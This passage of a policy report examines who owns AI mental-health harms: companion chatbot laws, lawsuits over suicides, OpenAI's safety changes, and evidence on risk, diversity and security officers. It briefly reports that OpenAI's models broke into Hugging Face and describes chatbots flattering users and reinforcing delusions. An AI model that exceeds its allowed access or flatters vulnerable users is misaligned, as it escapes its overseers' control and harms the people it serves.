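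Families had already sued another company, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. The mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide filed her suit in October 2024. A year later the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, and the ban took full effect in November 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with the mother and several other families.

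### The companion chatbot laws

The first law on companion chatbots to take effect was New York's, on 5 November 2025. It covers chatbots that simulate a continuing relationship with the user. Companies that offer them in the state must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The chatbot must also remind users regularly that it isn't human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

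Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect the following January. It too forbids a company to offer users a companion chatbot without maintaining a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The company must remind children to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

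From July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the office will publish the data. This will be the first time a public body counts any sign of the harm, although referrals are a poor measure of it. A rise could mean that more users are in danger or that chatbots have become better at detecting those who are.

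Both laws contain a gate by this report's definition, since they make continued use depend on a safeguard. But the gate is easy to pass, because the laws require a procedure without setting a minimum success rate. A company could comply with a procedure that misses many people. Lawyers may also dispute which general-purpose chatbots count as companions. The procedures concern suicide and self-harm, so a chatbot could encourage the man's delusion for weeks without triggering them.

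### What OpenAI changed, and when

OpenAI's record is detailed enough to compare outside pressure with the company's responses.

| Date | Outside pressure | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | Users complain that an update has made ChatGPT absurdly flattering | Withdraws the update within days; promises to block future launches over bad behaviour |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue | Admits the same day that safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
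| September 2025 | Two attorneys general write to the company about deaths; the Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven companies | Introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | California adopts SB 243 | Updates its model; publishes the figures on distress; adds tests for mental health emergencies and emotional reliance |
| November 2025–February 2026 | Seven more suits; dozens of attorneys general write about delusions | Starts estimating users' ages; retires GPT-4o, the model in many of the complaints |

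OpenAI introduced parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued, and the new tests after 62 days. It had begun some of this work earlier, and such features take time to develop, so the lawsuit probably sped up the changes more than it caused them.

OpenAI's response to the flattering update in spring 2025 is harder for the ownership view to explain, because it came before the suit and before either state's law took effect. OpenAI admitted that some testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, and that its pre-release checks did not include a test for flattery. In May it promised to treat problems such as deception and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them perfectly.

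That promise is a form of gating. No outside officer had demanded it, and it covers harms that the Preparedness Framework leaves out. But OpenAI didn't say how bad a model's behaviour would have to be, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the promise. The tests it added in October are now part of its standard safety testing, but they have the same limitation, because OpenAI has not published a score that a model must reach before release.

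Changes made without a fixed rule are also easy to reverse. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health, and that it could now relax most of those restrictions because it had dealt with the serious problems. Users can also press for reversals. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people complained that the company quickly restored it for paying customers. Some of the users most attached to the model were presumably among the people the new tests were meant to protect.

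### Whether anyone became an owner

Courts have become a forum in Bovens's sense, because they can make OpenAI explain itself and can impose consequences on it. But they don't manage the risk, because a judge hears about a death only after it has happened, and only if a family sues.

Parents come closer to owning the risk because they already had a duty to protect their children, and parental controls give them some authority over the chatbot. They can set hours when it is unavailable and turn off features such as memory. OpenAI may also alert them if its systems and reviewers detect signs that a teenager is in serious danger, which gives them the warning that the fourth step of the ownership mechanism requires. But the teenager has to agree to link the accounts and can later disconnect them. Most of the users in OpenAI's estimates are presumably adults, whose parents have no such controls.

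Clinicians have supplied expertise but have not gained decision-making power. OpenAI consulted many of them and in October 2025 appointed a council of eight experts on well-being, but the company remained responsible for the decisions. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) contrasts chatbots with clinicians, who accept a duty of care and work within enforceable legal limits. That duty covers only how they treat their own patients.

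Attorneys general are the best candidates. They have a public duty to enforce the law, and New York's can now act against a company that has no procedure for users at risk of suicide. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware also had influence over OpenAI because it needed them not to oppose its restructuring plan. On 5 September, they wrote to the company about the deaths. Under the terms they agreed with the company the next month, the safety committee of OpenAI's board can halt a release that the company's risk thresholds would allow.

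This was a significant concession because it lets the committee stop a model for a harm that the framework doesn't cover. But it gives that power to an internal risk owner and doesn't require the committee to use it for harms to mental health.

In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general sent AI companies a letter asking them to test models for "sycophantic and delusional outputs" before release. This was close to asking companies to make release depend on whether a model could harm a user with delusions. But the letter created no new legal duty to comply.

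Suicide and self-harm therefore now have partial owners in some states, while delusions have drawn official attention but no comparable duty covers them. If ownership matters, companies should soon treat suicide more strictly than delusions. Signs of this appear in the laws but not in OpenAI's framework, which has no threshold for either.

### Whether the harm is too hard to measure

A developer could explain the missing threshold without referring to who owns the risk. A threshold requires a test, and a test for mental health requires experts who can agree on what a safe answer looks like.

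Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports good evidence that psychiatrists often can't agree on how to rate AI responses. Kiana Jafari and her colleagues asked three board-certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented user messages. The psychiatrists disagreed most about the most dangerous cases, suicide and self-harm. When the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, opinions on safety, empathy and correctness were again almost evenly split.

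Interviews suggested that the three had different, equally legitimate approaches. One put immediate safety first, another tried to keep the person engaged, and the third paid most attention to culture. If one psychiatrist wants the chatbot to give a crisis number at once and another wants it to keep listening, averaging their scores may favour an answer that neither would give. Adding more raters doesn't solve this. Jafari recommends that developers keep the disagreements visible and treat them as a sign that a case needs human attention.

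OpenAI found something similar. The clinicians who rated its models' answers agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because raters sometimes agree by chance. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of answers and each considers half of all answers acceptable. They would agree on 50% by chance, so κ is (0.74 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.48, which researchers usually describe as moderate agreement. If each instead considers 80% acceptable, chance agreement rises to 68% and κ falls to 0.19.

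Morrin and colleagues argue that most tests grade a single reply or a short exchange, while real crises can develop over hundreds of messages. Each reply may look harmless even as the user sleeps less, sees fewer people and becomes more certain of a false belief. Two people can also write nearly the same words in very different states of mind, so a transcript alone can't show who is in danger.

These are serious objections to any precise measure of harm, but a test for whether to release a model doesn't require one. Psychiatrists may disagree about the best reply to a suicidal user and still agree that a chatbot should not suggest a method of suicide. A developer could begin by testing for failures that every rater condemns and leave the disputed answers to further research. The test might miss some of the danger, because the Stanford psychiatrists disagreed most about the highest-risk cases,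 but it would cover the failures that most clearly justify holding back a model.

Some tests also use longer conversations. Morrin and colleagues describe one with 12 turns that tracks whether a model confirms a delusion, helps with something harmful or suggests getting help. Another simulates 30 combinations of psychiatric vulnerability and what the user wants from the chatbot. OpenAI tested conversations of 40 turns. Its August 2025 model gave fewer good answers about suicide and self-harm as the conversation grew longer, while the October model remained more stable. On a difficult set of conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, OpenAI's automated grading rated 27% of the August model's answers as good, compared with 92% of the October model's. Developers could also set a minimum score on a test that can detect such a large improvement.

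Research on manipulation is further evidence against the argument from measurability. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers instructed a model to manipulate people's choices about simulated investments and dietary supplements, then compared these people with others who had not talked to an AI. They measured how often the model tried manipulative tactics and how well it succeeded.

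The model was least effective on health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another. A company would therefore need separate tests for each kind of decision, and King cautions that laboratory results may not hold in ordinary life. But Google set its threshold six months before it published these studies, while describing the research as new. Google labeled its threshold exploratory because measurement was uncertain, whereas OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has no tiers because the subject is new. The two companies must therefore differ for some reason other than how hard manipulation is to measure.

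### Guidance without an owner

Shared standards could make the measurements more consistent. In March 2026, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with members from industry, universities and civil society, brought more than 50 people to OpenAI's New York offices to discuss suicide and self-harm. The group included clinicians, AI company staff, and people who had experienced a suicidal crisis.

Saltz and Leibowicz, who prepared the background paper, found that companies were mostly working in isolation. The industry had not agreed on how to recognise a user at risk, when to involve a human service or how to tell whether an intervention had worked. Companies were reluctant to share what they knew because of competition and legal risk. The lawsuits may therefore have pushed each company to improve its product while making it less willing to tell others how.

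The paper offers clinical practice as a starting point. Clinicians often use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives them common terms for describing how serious a risk is. Crisis services also train ordinary people as "gatekeepers", who ask someone directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. One participant in the consultation wondered whether a chatbot could be a gatekeeper.

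A court or legislature that chose the wrong safeguard could make some users less safe. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a conversation can abandon a person in a crisis, and Morrin and colleagues compare it to a therapist walking out of the room. Both views conflict with the Raines' request that ChatGPT automatically end conversations about suicide methods.

Saltz and Leibowicz also quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide in the next couple of years. Society still holds clinicians to a duty of care, because it judges them largely by whether they took reasonable steps rather than whether they predicted every death. The same approach would work for an AI company, so the difficulty of predicting harm is a weak reason for having no rule.

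Partnership on AI has helped develop common terms for the harm, which is the first step of the ownership mechanism, but nobody has to use them. It did not try to supply the accountability. Its workshop did not focus on enforcement or liability, and the paper leaves external oversight out of its scope.

### Child sexual abuse material

US federal law on sexual images of children is an example of a more complete system. An online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible, and the center passes reports to the police. The service must also keep the material for a year so that investigators can use it. Since 2024, a large service that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation and up to $1 million for later ones.

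The law doesn't require companies to search for the material, though many do. OpenAI scans what users upload, bans those who share or request such images, and reports them. It sent the center about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 a year earlier. OpenAI had gained many users, let them upload images in more of its products, and improved its detection, so the 80-fold increase in reports doesn't mean that abuse grew by as much.

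Developers have also promised to check for this harm before release. In April 2024 a group that included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to release models only after evaluating them for child safety, but none of the companies put this condition in the framework that governs catastrophic risks.

Ease of measurement doesn't explain this strictness. In most countries it is a crime to create or possess such images, so a tester can't legally ask a model for them and count how often it complies. In November 2025, Britain proposed changing its law to let authorised testers do this. Companies made their promise before then, when this test was mostly illegal, while tests for delusions were legal and available.

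Criminal law, public revulsion and the absence of any legitimate use would also push companies to be strict, so the center isn't the only cause. Images are also easier to identify than a worsening delusion. The system can still fail badly. Around the beginning of 2026, users of X got xAI's Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people, some of them children. The company restricted the feature in January, after regulators in several countries had opened investigations or threatened action.

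The center gives companies somewhere to send each case. If OpenAI finds an abuse image, its staff know whom to tell, what to send and what happens if they don't. If it finds signs that an adult user is developing a delusion, no law names a recipient, and reporting the user might do harm. He has committed no crime and may not want a visit from the police or a doctor, and users who feared being reported might stop confiding in anyone. Copying the reporting duty unchanged would therefore be a mistake. A better model might be Morrin and colleagues' proposal, in which doctors report cases and patients decide whether to share their conversations.

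### Products and frameworks

The dates support the idea that companies under pressure change their products sooner than their frameworks. Between August 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI added controls, tests and age estimates, and retired a model. Its Preparedness Framework still had the same three tracked categories in November 2026, 15 months after the Raines sued.

It isn't clear that the pressure came from risk owners. It came first from users, then from grieving families and journalists, none of whom had a duty to manage the risk. New York's law took effect after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and made most of its other changes of 2025. Legislators may have influenced the company before they passed anything, since it could see the bills coming, but fear of bad publicity could also explain the changes.

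OpenAI's framework has also had little opportunity to change, because the company has not published a new version since April 2025. Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025 and April 2026, and Anthropic revised its own several times in 2026. None of these revisions added a threshold for harm to mental health, but Google DeepMind's show that a company can add a new harm to its framework within months when it wants to.

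Altman mentioned mental health when he advertised for a Head of Preparedness, which at least links the issue to the people who run OpenAI's framework. But OpenAI started rewriting the framework because of the Hugging Face break-in. The monitoring it introduced in response adds about 20% to its computing needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI accepted this increase within weeks of the break-in, a single incident in which nobody died.

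## What appointing a responsible officer changes in an organization

On the ownership view, an organization pays more attention to a harm once somebody has to answer for it. AI companies have had responsible officers for only a few years, so most of the evidence comes from other employers, especially banks and hospitals. Nearly all of it concerns inside owners, and the results conflict.

### Diversity officers and committees

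The best evidence for the assumption comes from a study of promotion. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied which of seven diversity programmes helped women and black Americans into management. They used the yearly workforce figures that 708 private American workplaces sent to the federal government between 1971 and 2002, and asked the same employers when they had started each programme.

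Three of the programmes made somebody responsible for progress. Employers set up a committee, appointed full-time diversity staff, or adopted an affirmative action plan, under which an officer sets goals and reviews the results every year. Two others tried to reduce managers' bias, through training or by scoring managers on diversity in their performance reviews. The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed after an employer adopted a programme. A dash marks a change too small to distinguish from chance.

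| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
| Scoring managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |

The other two programmes, networking and mentoring, had modest and uneven effects.

A change in odds can sound larger than the change in numbers of people. In the average workplace that set up a committee, 1.4% of managers were black women, which gives odds of 0.014 ÷ 0.986, or 0.0142. Raising those odds by 27% gives 0.0180, and the share becomes 0.0180 ÷ 1.0180, or about 1.8%. That is one more black woman for every 250 managers.

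Kalev and colleagues take their explanation from the sociologist Max Weber, who thought executives should appoint specialists to pursue specialized goals. If everyone shares responsibility for diversity but it is nobody's main job, managers with production targets will neglect it. A committee or an officer keeps checking the figures. Diversity training also worked better for white women in workplaces where somebody was responsible for progress.

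Outside pressure also made a difference. The odds rose for white women and black men after a federal agency reviewed an employer's compliance with affirmative action rules, and for all three groups after a discrimination lawsuit. Winning a federal contract, which made an employer subject to those rules, did not by itself increase diversity. This fits Bovens's view that a duty amounts to accountability only when a forum can ask questions and impose consequences.

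The employers chose their own programmes, so an employer that had already decided to change might have appointed an officer and promoted more women as a result. Kalev and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each workplace with its own past and checking whether the change had begun two or three years before the programme did, and their results held. They could not tell from their data whether anyone reached the executive ranks, because the federal category of "managers" covers everyone above a first-line supervisor.

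A more important limit for AI is that these employers appointed their officers after Congress had outlawed discrimination and the government had begun counting employees by race and sex. The study shows that an officer can improve a number the organization already has to report, but not that an officer will notice a harm nobody is counting.

### Chief risk officers at banks

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017), a study of banks by a team that included one of the same researchers, suggests the opposite. After a series of scandals, American regulators tightened their rules on risk-taking in the early 2000s, and many banks responded by appointing a chief risk officer. The study examined how the banks' holdings of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset, such as a bond or a currency, then changed.

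The study covered the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. According to a University of Toronto article on the study, banks with a chief risk officer used substantially more of the riskiest derivatives, such as credit derivatives and privately negotiated options. They did not use more futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

Pernell and her colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the officers had the wrong goal. Risk managers gained influence in the turbulent 1980s and lost some of it in the boom of the 1990s, so they began to present themselves as experts in maximizing risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit relative to the risk taken. Suppose one trade is expected to earn $10 million and could lose $100 million, while another is expected to earn $45 million and could lose $300 million. An officer who maximizes the ratio of profit to risk will recommend the second trade,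 at 15% against 10%, although the bank could lose three times as much.

The other explanation is "organizational licensing". Psychologists use the term moral licensing for a tendency to behave worse after doing something good, as if the good deed had earned permission. Pernell and colleagues suggest that, similarly, once a bank has a senior executive in charge of risk, the managers of its trading desks assume that someone else is handling the problem and police themselves less. Product teams at an AI company could likewise think less about vulnerable users after the company appoints a head of mental health.

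The holdings fit both explanations but can't show what the traders were thinking, so licensing remains a plausible guess. Pernell notes that many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the 2008 crisis but had much less trouble with derivatives. She wonders whether the Canadian officers had a different agenda, or whether chief executives and investors restrained them.

A later study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), used a change in the law to separate the effect of having a risk officer from the effect of being the kind of bank that appoints one. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. The study followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and measured risk by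 how much a bank's share price moved from day to day and by its average loss on the worst 5% of days.

Their first test compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied:

effect = (change in risk at the forced banks) − (change in risk at the others)

The subtraction removes whatever affected both groups, such as the economic recovery. A second test compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Neither test showed that a committee or an officer reduced risk, and the first gave weak evidence that an officer increased it. Risk fell after the act passed, so other parts of the law may have reduced it.

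### Why the results differ

The effect of appointing a risk officer seems to depend partly on the officer's power. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted anyone with "risk" in an executive title, which shows that a bank has filled the post but not how much influence the officer has. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure that influence. Their index for the 74 largest listed bank holding companies includes whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met.

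Banks that scored well in 2006 went into the financial crisis with fewer risky mortgage securities, traded fewer derivatives and had fewer bad loans. From 2000 to 2008, when a bank's score rose by one standard deviation (a measure of spread), its risk of extreme losses fell by 0.62 standard deviations the next year. A bank that becomes more cautious might both strengthen its risk officer and take fewer risks, and statistical corrections can't fully rule this out. Still, the result suggests how one study could find no effect from the title alone while another finds that a well-paid officer with an attentive board reduces risk.

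The officer's goal probably also matters. A diversity officer succeeds if more women become managers, and the company's yearly report to the government shows whether they have. A chief risk officer who promises better risk-adjusted returns can look successful for years before a crash. Many of the banks that took on risky derivatives had therefore given an officer power and a goal that conflicted with safety.

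Licensing is harder to reconcile with the diversity study. If managers relaxed once they had a diversity officer, training should have worked less well in those workplaces, but it worked better for white women. This may be because the officer kept sending each department its own figures, which made it hard for managers to treat diversity as someone else's job.

An AI company's safety officer could resemble either kind. An officer whose job is to find a way to release each model with acceptable safeguards is much like a banker who seeks the best return for a given risk.

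### Security executives and data breaches

The ownership view relies heavily on the chief information security officer (CISO), so it matters whether appointing one prevents breaches. Simply comparing companies with and without a CISO can't show this, because companies often appoint one after something has gone wrong. Target hired its first CISO in 2014, the year after a large data breach, as CIO Dive notes. The title can also be a signal to insurers and business partners.

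Research on larger samples finds the same sequence. Gao (2023), in *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, found that S&P 1500 companies were more likely to put a CISO in top management after a breach, or when competitors had done so. *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021) found that companies advertise more security jobs in the months after an attack. A survey would therefore find CISOs at many companies with a bad record, even if every CISO had made their company safer. A good CISO may also detect intrusions that a predecessor missed, which makes the record look worse.

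Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) combined records of more than 5,000 US hospitals with 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013, and separated hospitals that adopted security practices in substance from those that adopted them symbolically. *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*, a summary from Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business, reports that buying more security systems did not by itself reduce breaches. Symbolic adopters got little protection from their systems, and the other hospitals benefited only after a delay. The researchers inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters partly from traits such as size, age and ownership, so the classification is partly indirect. The study still suggests that the CISO with the flawed pharmacy software needs colleagues who will take a machine off the network when she tells them to.

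Executives other than the responsible officer matter too. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* examined breaches from 2005 to 2017 and found fewer breaches at companies whose chief executives had a background in IT. It argues that no executive can reduce the risk of breaches alone.

None of these studies shows that appointing a CISO reduces breaches. One recent result resembles the finding about banks. *Chief Information Security Officers on Top Management Teams* (Gao, Wattal and Thatcher, 2025) found that companies with a CISO in top management innovate more, partly because the officer enables them to adopt technologies that carry security risks. That may be good for the companies and their customers, but it means that they use some of the protection to take new risks.

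Many CISOs also don't meet regularly with their boards. In a 2024 survey described by IT Brew, 16% had only ad hoc meetings with the board and 11% never met it, while 42% met it quarterly and 5% monthly.

### When having to answer improves judgement

Psychologists have also studied accountability in controlled experiments, usually by telling some volunteers that they will have to justify a decision and telling others nothing. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed these experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that only certain kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically.

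Accountability improves judgment most when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached the decision, not about any particular outcome. People who already know what the audience wants to hear tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. Accountability can also make some errors worse, because people who are anxious to justify themselves may give weight to irrelevant details.

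Most of the experiments involved volunteers making low-stakes decisions in front of strangers, so the results may not carry over to a company. For example, Kalev and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that people assign jobs with less bias when they expect a review, but in real workplaces, scoring managers on diversity helped white women and seemed to hurt black men.

Suppose a safety officer at an AI company assesses a model after the company has publicly committed to a launch date, and reports to a chief executive who plainly wants to launch. Based on Lerner and Tetlock's review, we would expect the officer to make a well-argued case for release. The officer is likely to express more honest doubt if the assessment happens earlier and is for an outside expert whose view the officer can't predict.

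### Privacy officers and ethics owners

Interviews can show how an officer decides what counts as a problem, which breach statistics can't. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed nine American chief privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders. The officers described privacy as more than obtaining consent and following rules. They tried to work out what customers would expect a company to do with their data, and to get involved in product design before a problem arose.

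The officers attributed much of this influence to the Federal Trade Commission. Its power to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices is broad, and companies couldn't be sure what it would object to next. A company without a fixed list of prohibited acts needs someone to judge what might go wrong, and that person has a reason to consider harms that no rule mentions. State laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches also helped, because the resulting headlines got boards' attention.

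Bamberger and Mulligan's study is the best evidence that a risk owner inside a company can broaden the range of harms the company considers. However, they relied on nine successful officers' descriptions of their own work and did not measure whether customers' data was any safer. The officers' influence also depended on an outside regulator.

People responsible for ethics in technology companies have had less to rely on. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed such people, whom they called "ethics owners", for *Owning Ethics* (2019). They found that ethics owners had to work within three common Silicon Valley beliefs: that talented engineers can be trusted to find the right answer, that technology can fix most problems, and that the market limits what a company can afford to do. Ethics owners could get support for a checklist or a software tool that measures bias, but it was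 harder for them to argue that a profitable product should not exist.

The interviews can't show how common this was, but the study identifies one way an owner can shorten a list of harms. An ethics owner who wants to keep colleagues' support will choose the problems they already know how to solve. Mulligan and her co-authors made a similar argument about whole companies in their work on AI governance.

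### Offices created for show

The sociologist Lauren Edelman gave a more sceptical account of why organizations create these posts. American civil rights law prohibited discrimination but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. In a 1992 study of 346 organizations, Edelman argued that employers responded by creating visible structures, such as equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, that signalled attention to the law. These structures could send that signal whether or not they changed who got hired.

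Edelman and several colleagues later examined 35 years of federal court decisions and found that judges increasingly treated the existence of such a structure as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether it worked. Employers had in effect helped write the standard by which courts judged them. In Power's terms, the office managed the employer's own exposure, and it could succeed at this even if discrimination continued.

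An office that a company creates for show can still do some good, because some of the specialists it hires will take the job seriously. According to Kalev and colleagues, Edelman and Stephen Petterson found that equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity by themselves, but they expanded recruitment programmes that did.

Edelman's work gives reason for caution about laws that would require AI companies to appoint safety officers. A regulator can easily check that the post exists, but to find out whether the officer has ever delayed a release, it needs access to the company's records and someone able to understand them.

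### Blame and authority

Two American cases raised fears that security officers would be blamed for other people's decisions. In November 2016, hackers told Uber that they had copied data on 57 million riders and drivers. Ten days earlier, Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, had testified to the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating a previous breach. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme for rewarding researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

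Uber's new management disclosed the breach a year later and dismissed Sullivan. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Sullivan had a good deal of authority and used it to hide the breach, so his case isn't a clear example of blame without authority. The jury convicted him for the concealment, not for failing to keep the hackers out. But trial evidence showed that Uber's chief executive at the time had known about the payment, and prosecutors did not charge him.

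The case against Timothy Brown of SolarWinds comes closer. SolarWinds makes network management software, and in 2020 it emerged that attackers had hidden malicious code in an update that went to thousands of customers. The US government linked the attackers to Russian intelligence. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and Brown, who ran its security and later became its CISO, accusing them of misleading investors about its defences. The complaint quoted internal presentations in which Brown had warned that critical assets were in a "very vulnerable state".

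In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the commission pursue a fraud claim about a security statement on the company's website. The commission dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so neither Brown nor the company paid a penalty.

Brown warned his colleagues about the danger, as an owner is supposed to, and the government then used the warning as evidence against him. An officer who has followed the case might put less in writing. That would weaken the second step of the ownership mechanism, in which owners count and record incidents. The commission's position had some basis, though, because investors are entitled to a public statement that matches what the company knows.

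Boards may distribute blame more carefully than these cases suggest. An LSE article describes a study of when boards at 348 companies removed their chief information officers after a breach. The study linked removals to breaches caused by deficiencies in the company's systems, which the officer could have controlled. Gao found that pay also affects how quickly companies disclose breaches. Companies that paid their technology executives more disclosed breaches to the commission sooner, while those that paid other executives more disclosed them later. An officer who wants to speak up may therefore have to overcome opposition from colleagues who would lose by it.

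### Officers and safety teams at AI companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has considerable formal power because the officer approves decisions to develop and release models. The company has also given the post to someone senior, appointing Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, in October 2024. By Ellul and Yerramilli's measure, an officer with this power and rank might reduce risk. Kaplan's appointment is less reassuring by Lerner and Tetlock's, because someone who leads research on the models has already committed himself to building them.

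Anthropic's current policy is meant to keep the officer from judging alone. Staff can report breaches anonymously and can choose a recipient who does not work under the officer. A complaint about the officer can go to a board member, and the board receives quarterly updates on all such reports. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions. If the company justifies a release largely by arguing that competitors' models already pose the same danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

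About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. Edelman's criticism applies here because the review covers procedure and not results, so a company could pass every year while its safeguards failed.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and had divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

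In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks. This is close to the recommendation by Campos and colleagues that each risk have one named owner. With this arrangement, the specialists know their subjects and Jain can compare their findings. But the three subjects are exactly the three categories the framework tracks, and none of the three leaders has a reason to ask which risks are missing from them.

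The European Union's Code of Practice goes further than either company's policy in specifying who should own a risk. Companies that sign it promise to assign responsibility for each systemic risk at every level of the organization. The owner should be an executive who runs the activity that creates the risk, such as the head of research or of a product. An executive who does not run such an activity supports and monitors the owner. A board committee oversees both, and internal or outside reviewers check the process. The company must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power.

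This division of roles directly addresses organizational licensing, because researchers can't easily assume that a risk belongs to somebody else if the head of research owns it. But the owner also has the strongest motive to call the risk acceptable, so the arrangement depends heavily on whether the monitoring executive can object. The code also makes owners answerable to an outside body, the EU's AI Office. Companies send it their frameworks, it can ask for more information, and the AI Act allows large fines. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

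On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the teams and auditors are supposed to be in place.

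Voluntary standards can still be useful. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed another voluntary document, from the White House and leading AI companies, as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left questions open. But the federal agency whose reviews improved diversity could cancel an employer's contracts. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays is less free to give it bad news, and Power's work on accountants shows how auditors can become preoccupied with protecting themselves.

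The table compares the four arrangements.

| Inside owner | Authority | Resources | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves development and release | Oversees allocation; the policy sets no budget | Board and trust, with outside review in some cases |
| OpenAI's leaders for each risk | Lead the work on one tracked category | Research staff | Head of safety and the board's safety committee |
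| Owners under the EU code | Run the research or product that creates the risk | The code requires staff, money, information and computing power | Board committee and the EU's AI Office |
| Safety teams under the White House Accord | Depends on the company and the coming standards | Depends on the company | Auditors whom the company hires |

### Whether an officer can add a harm

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can manage the harms already listed in the company's policy alone, but adding a harm to the list requires changing the policy. The officer and the chief executive propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

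The officer and the chief executive could also add a threat to the next Risk Report, which would be quicker than amending the policy. Each report must cover the threats in the policy but can include others, and it must explain how Anthropic chose the threats it assesses. The officer and chief executive would still have to show that the new threat was catastrophic as the policy defines it, which would be difficult for delusions. The harm would then be monitored, but it would have no threshold.

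The EU code requires companies to look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies. Auditors under the White House Accord are less likely to suggest additional risks, since auditors usually compare a company's conduct with a standard someone else wrote. If the January standards require companies to search for harms they have missed, auditors could check that they searched.

OpenAI's record shows how a company can recognize a harm without naming a leader for it. Altman had mentioned mental health when he advertised for a Head of Preparedness, but when the company listed its leaders for particular risks in August 2026, it named none for mental health. Other staff work on it, but the people who decide whether a model crosses a threshold are responsible for other subjects.

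The privacy officers could warn their colleagues that a regulator with broad powers might punish a failure that nobody had yet put on a list, an advantage that these safety officers mostly lack. State attorneys general could become that kind of regulator for mental health, because they enforce similarly broad consumer protection laws and have already written to AI companies about delusions. If one of them won a case, a safety officer who wanted a threshold for delusions could argue that leaving delusions out of the framework was a legal risk.
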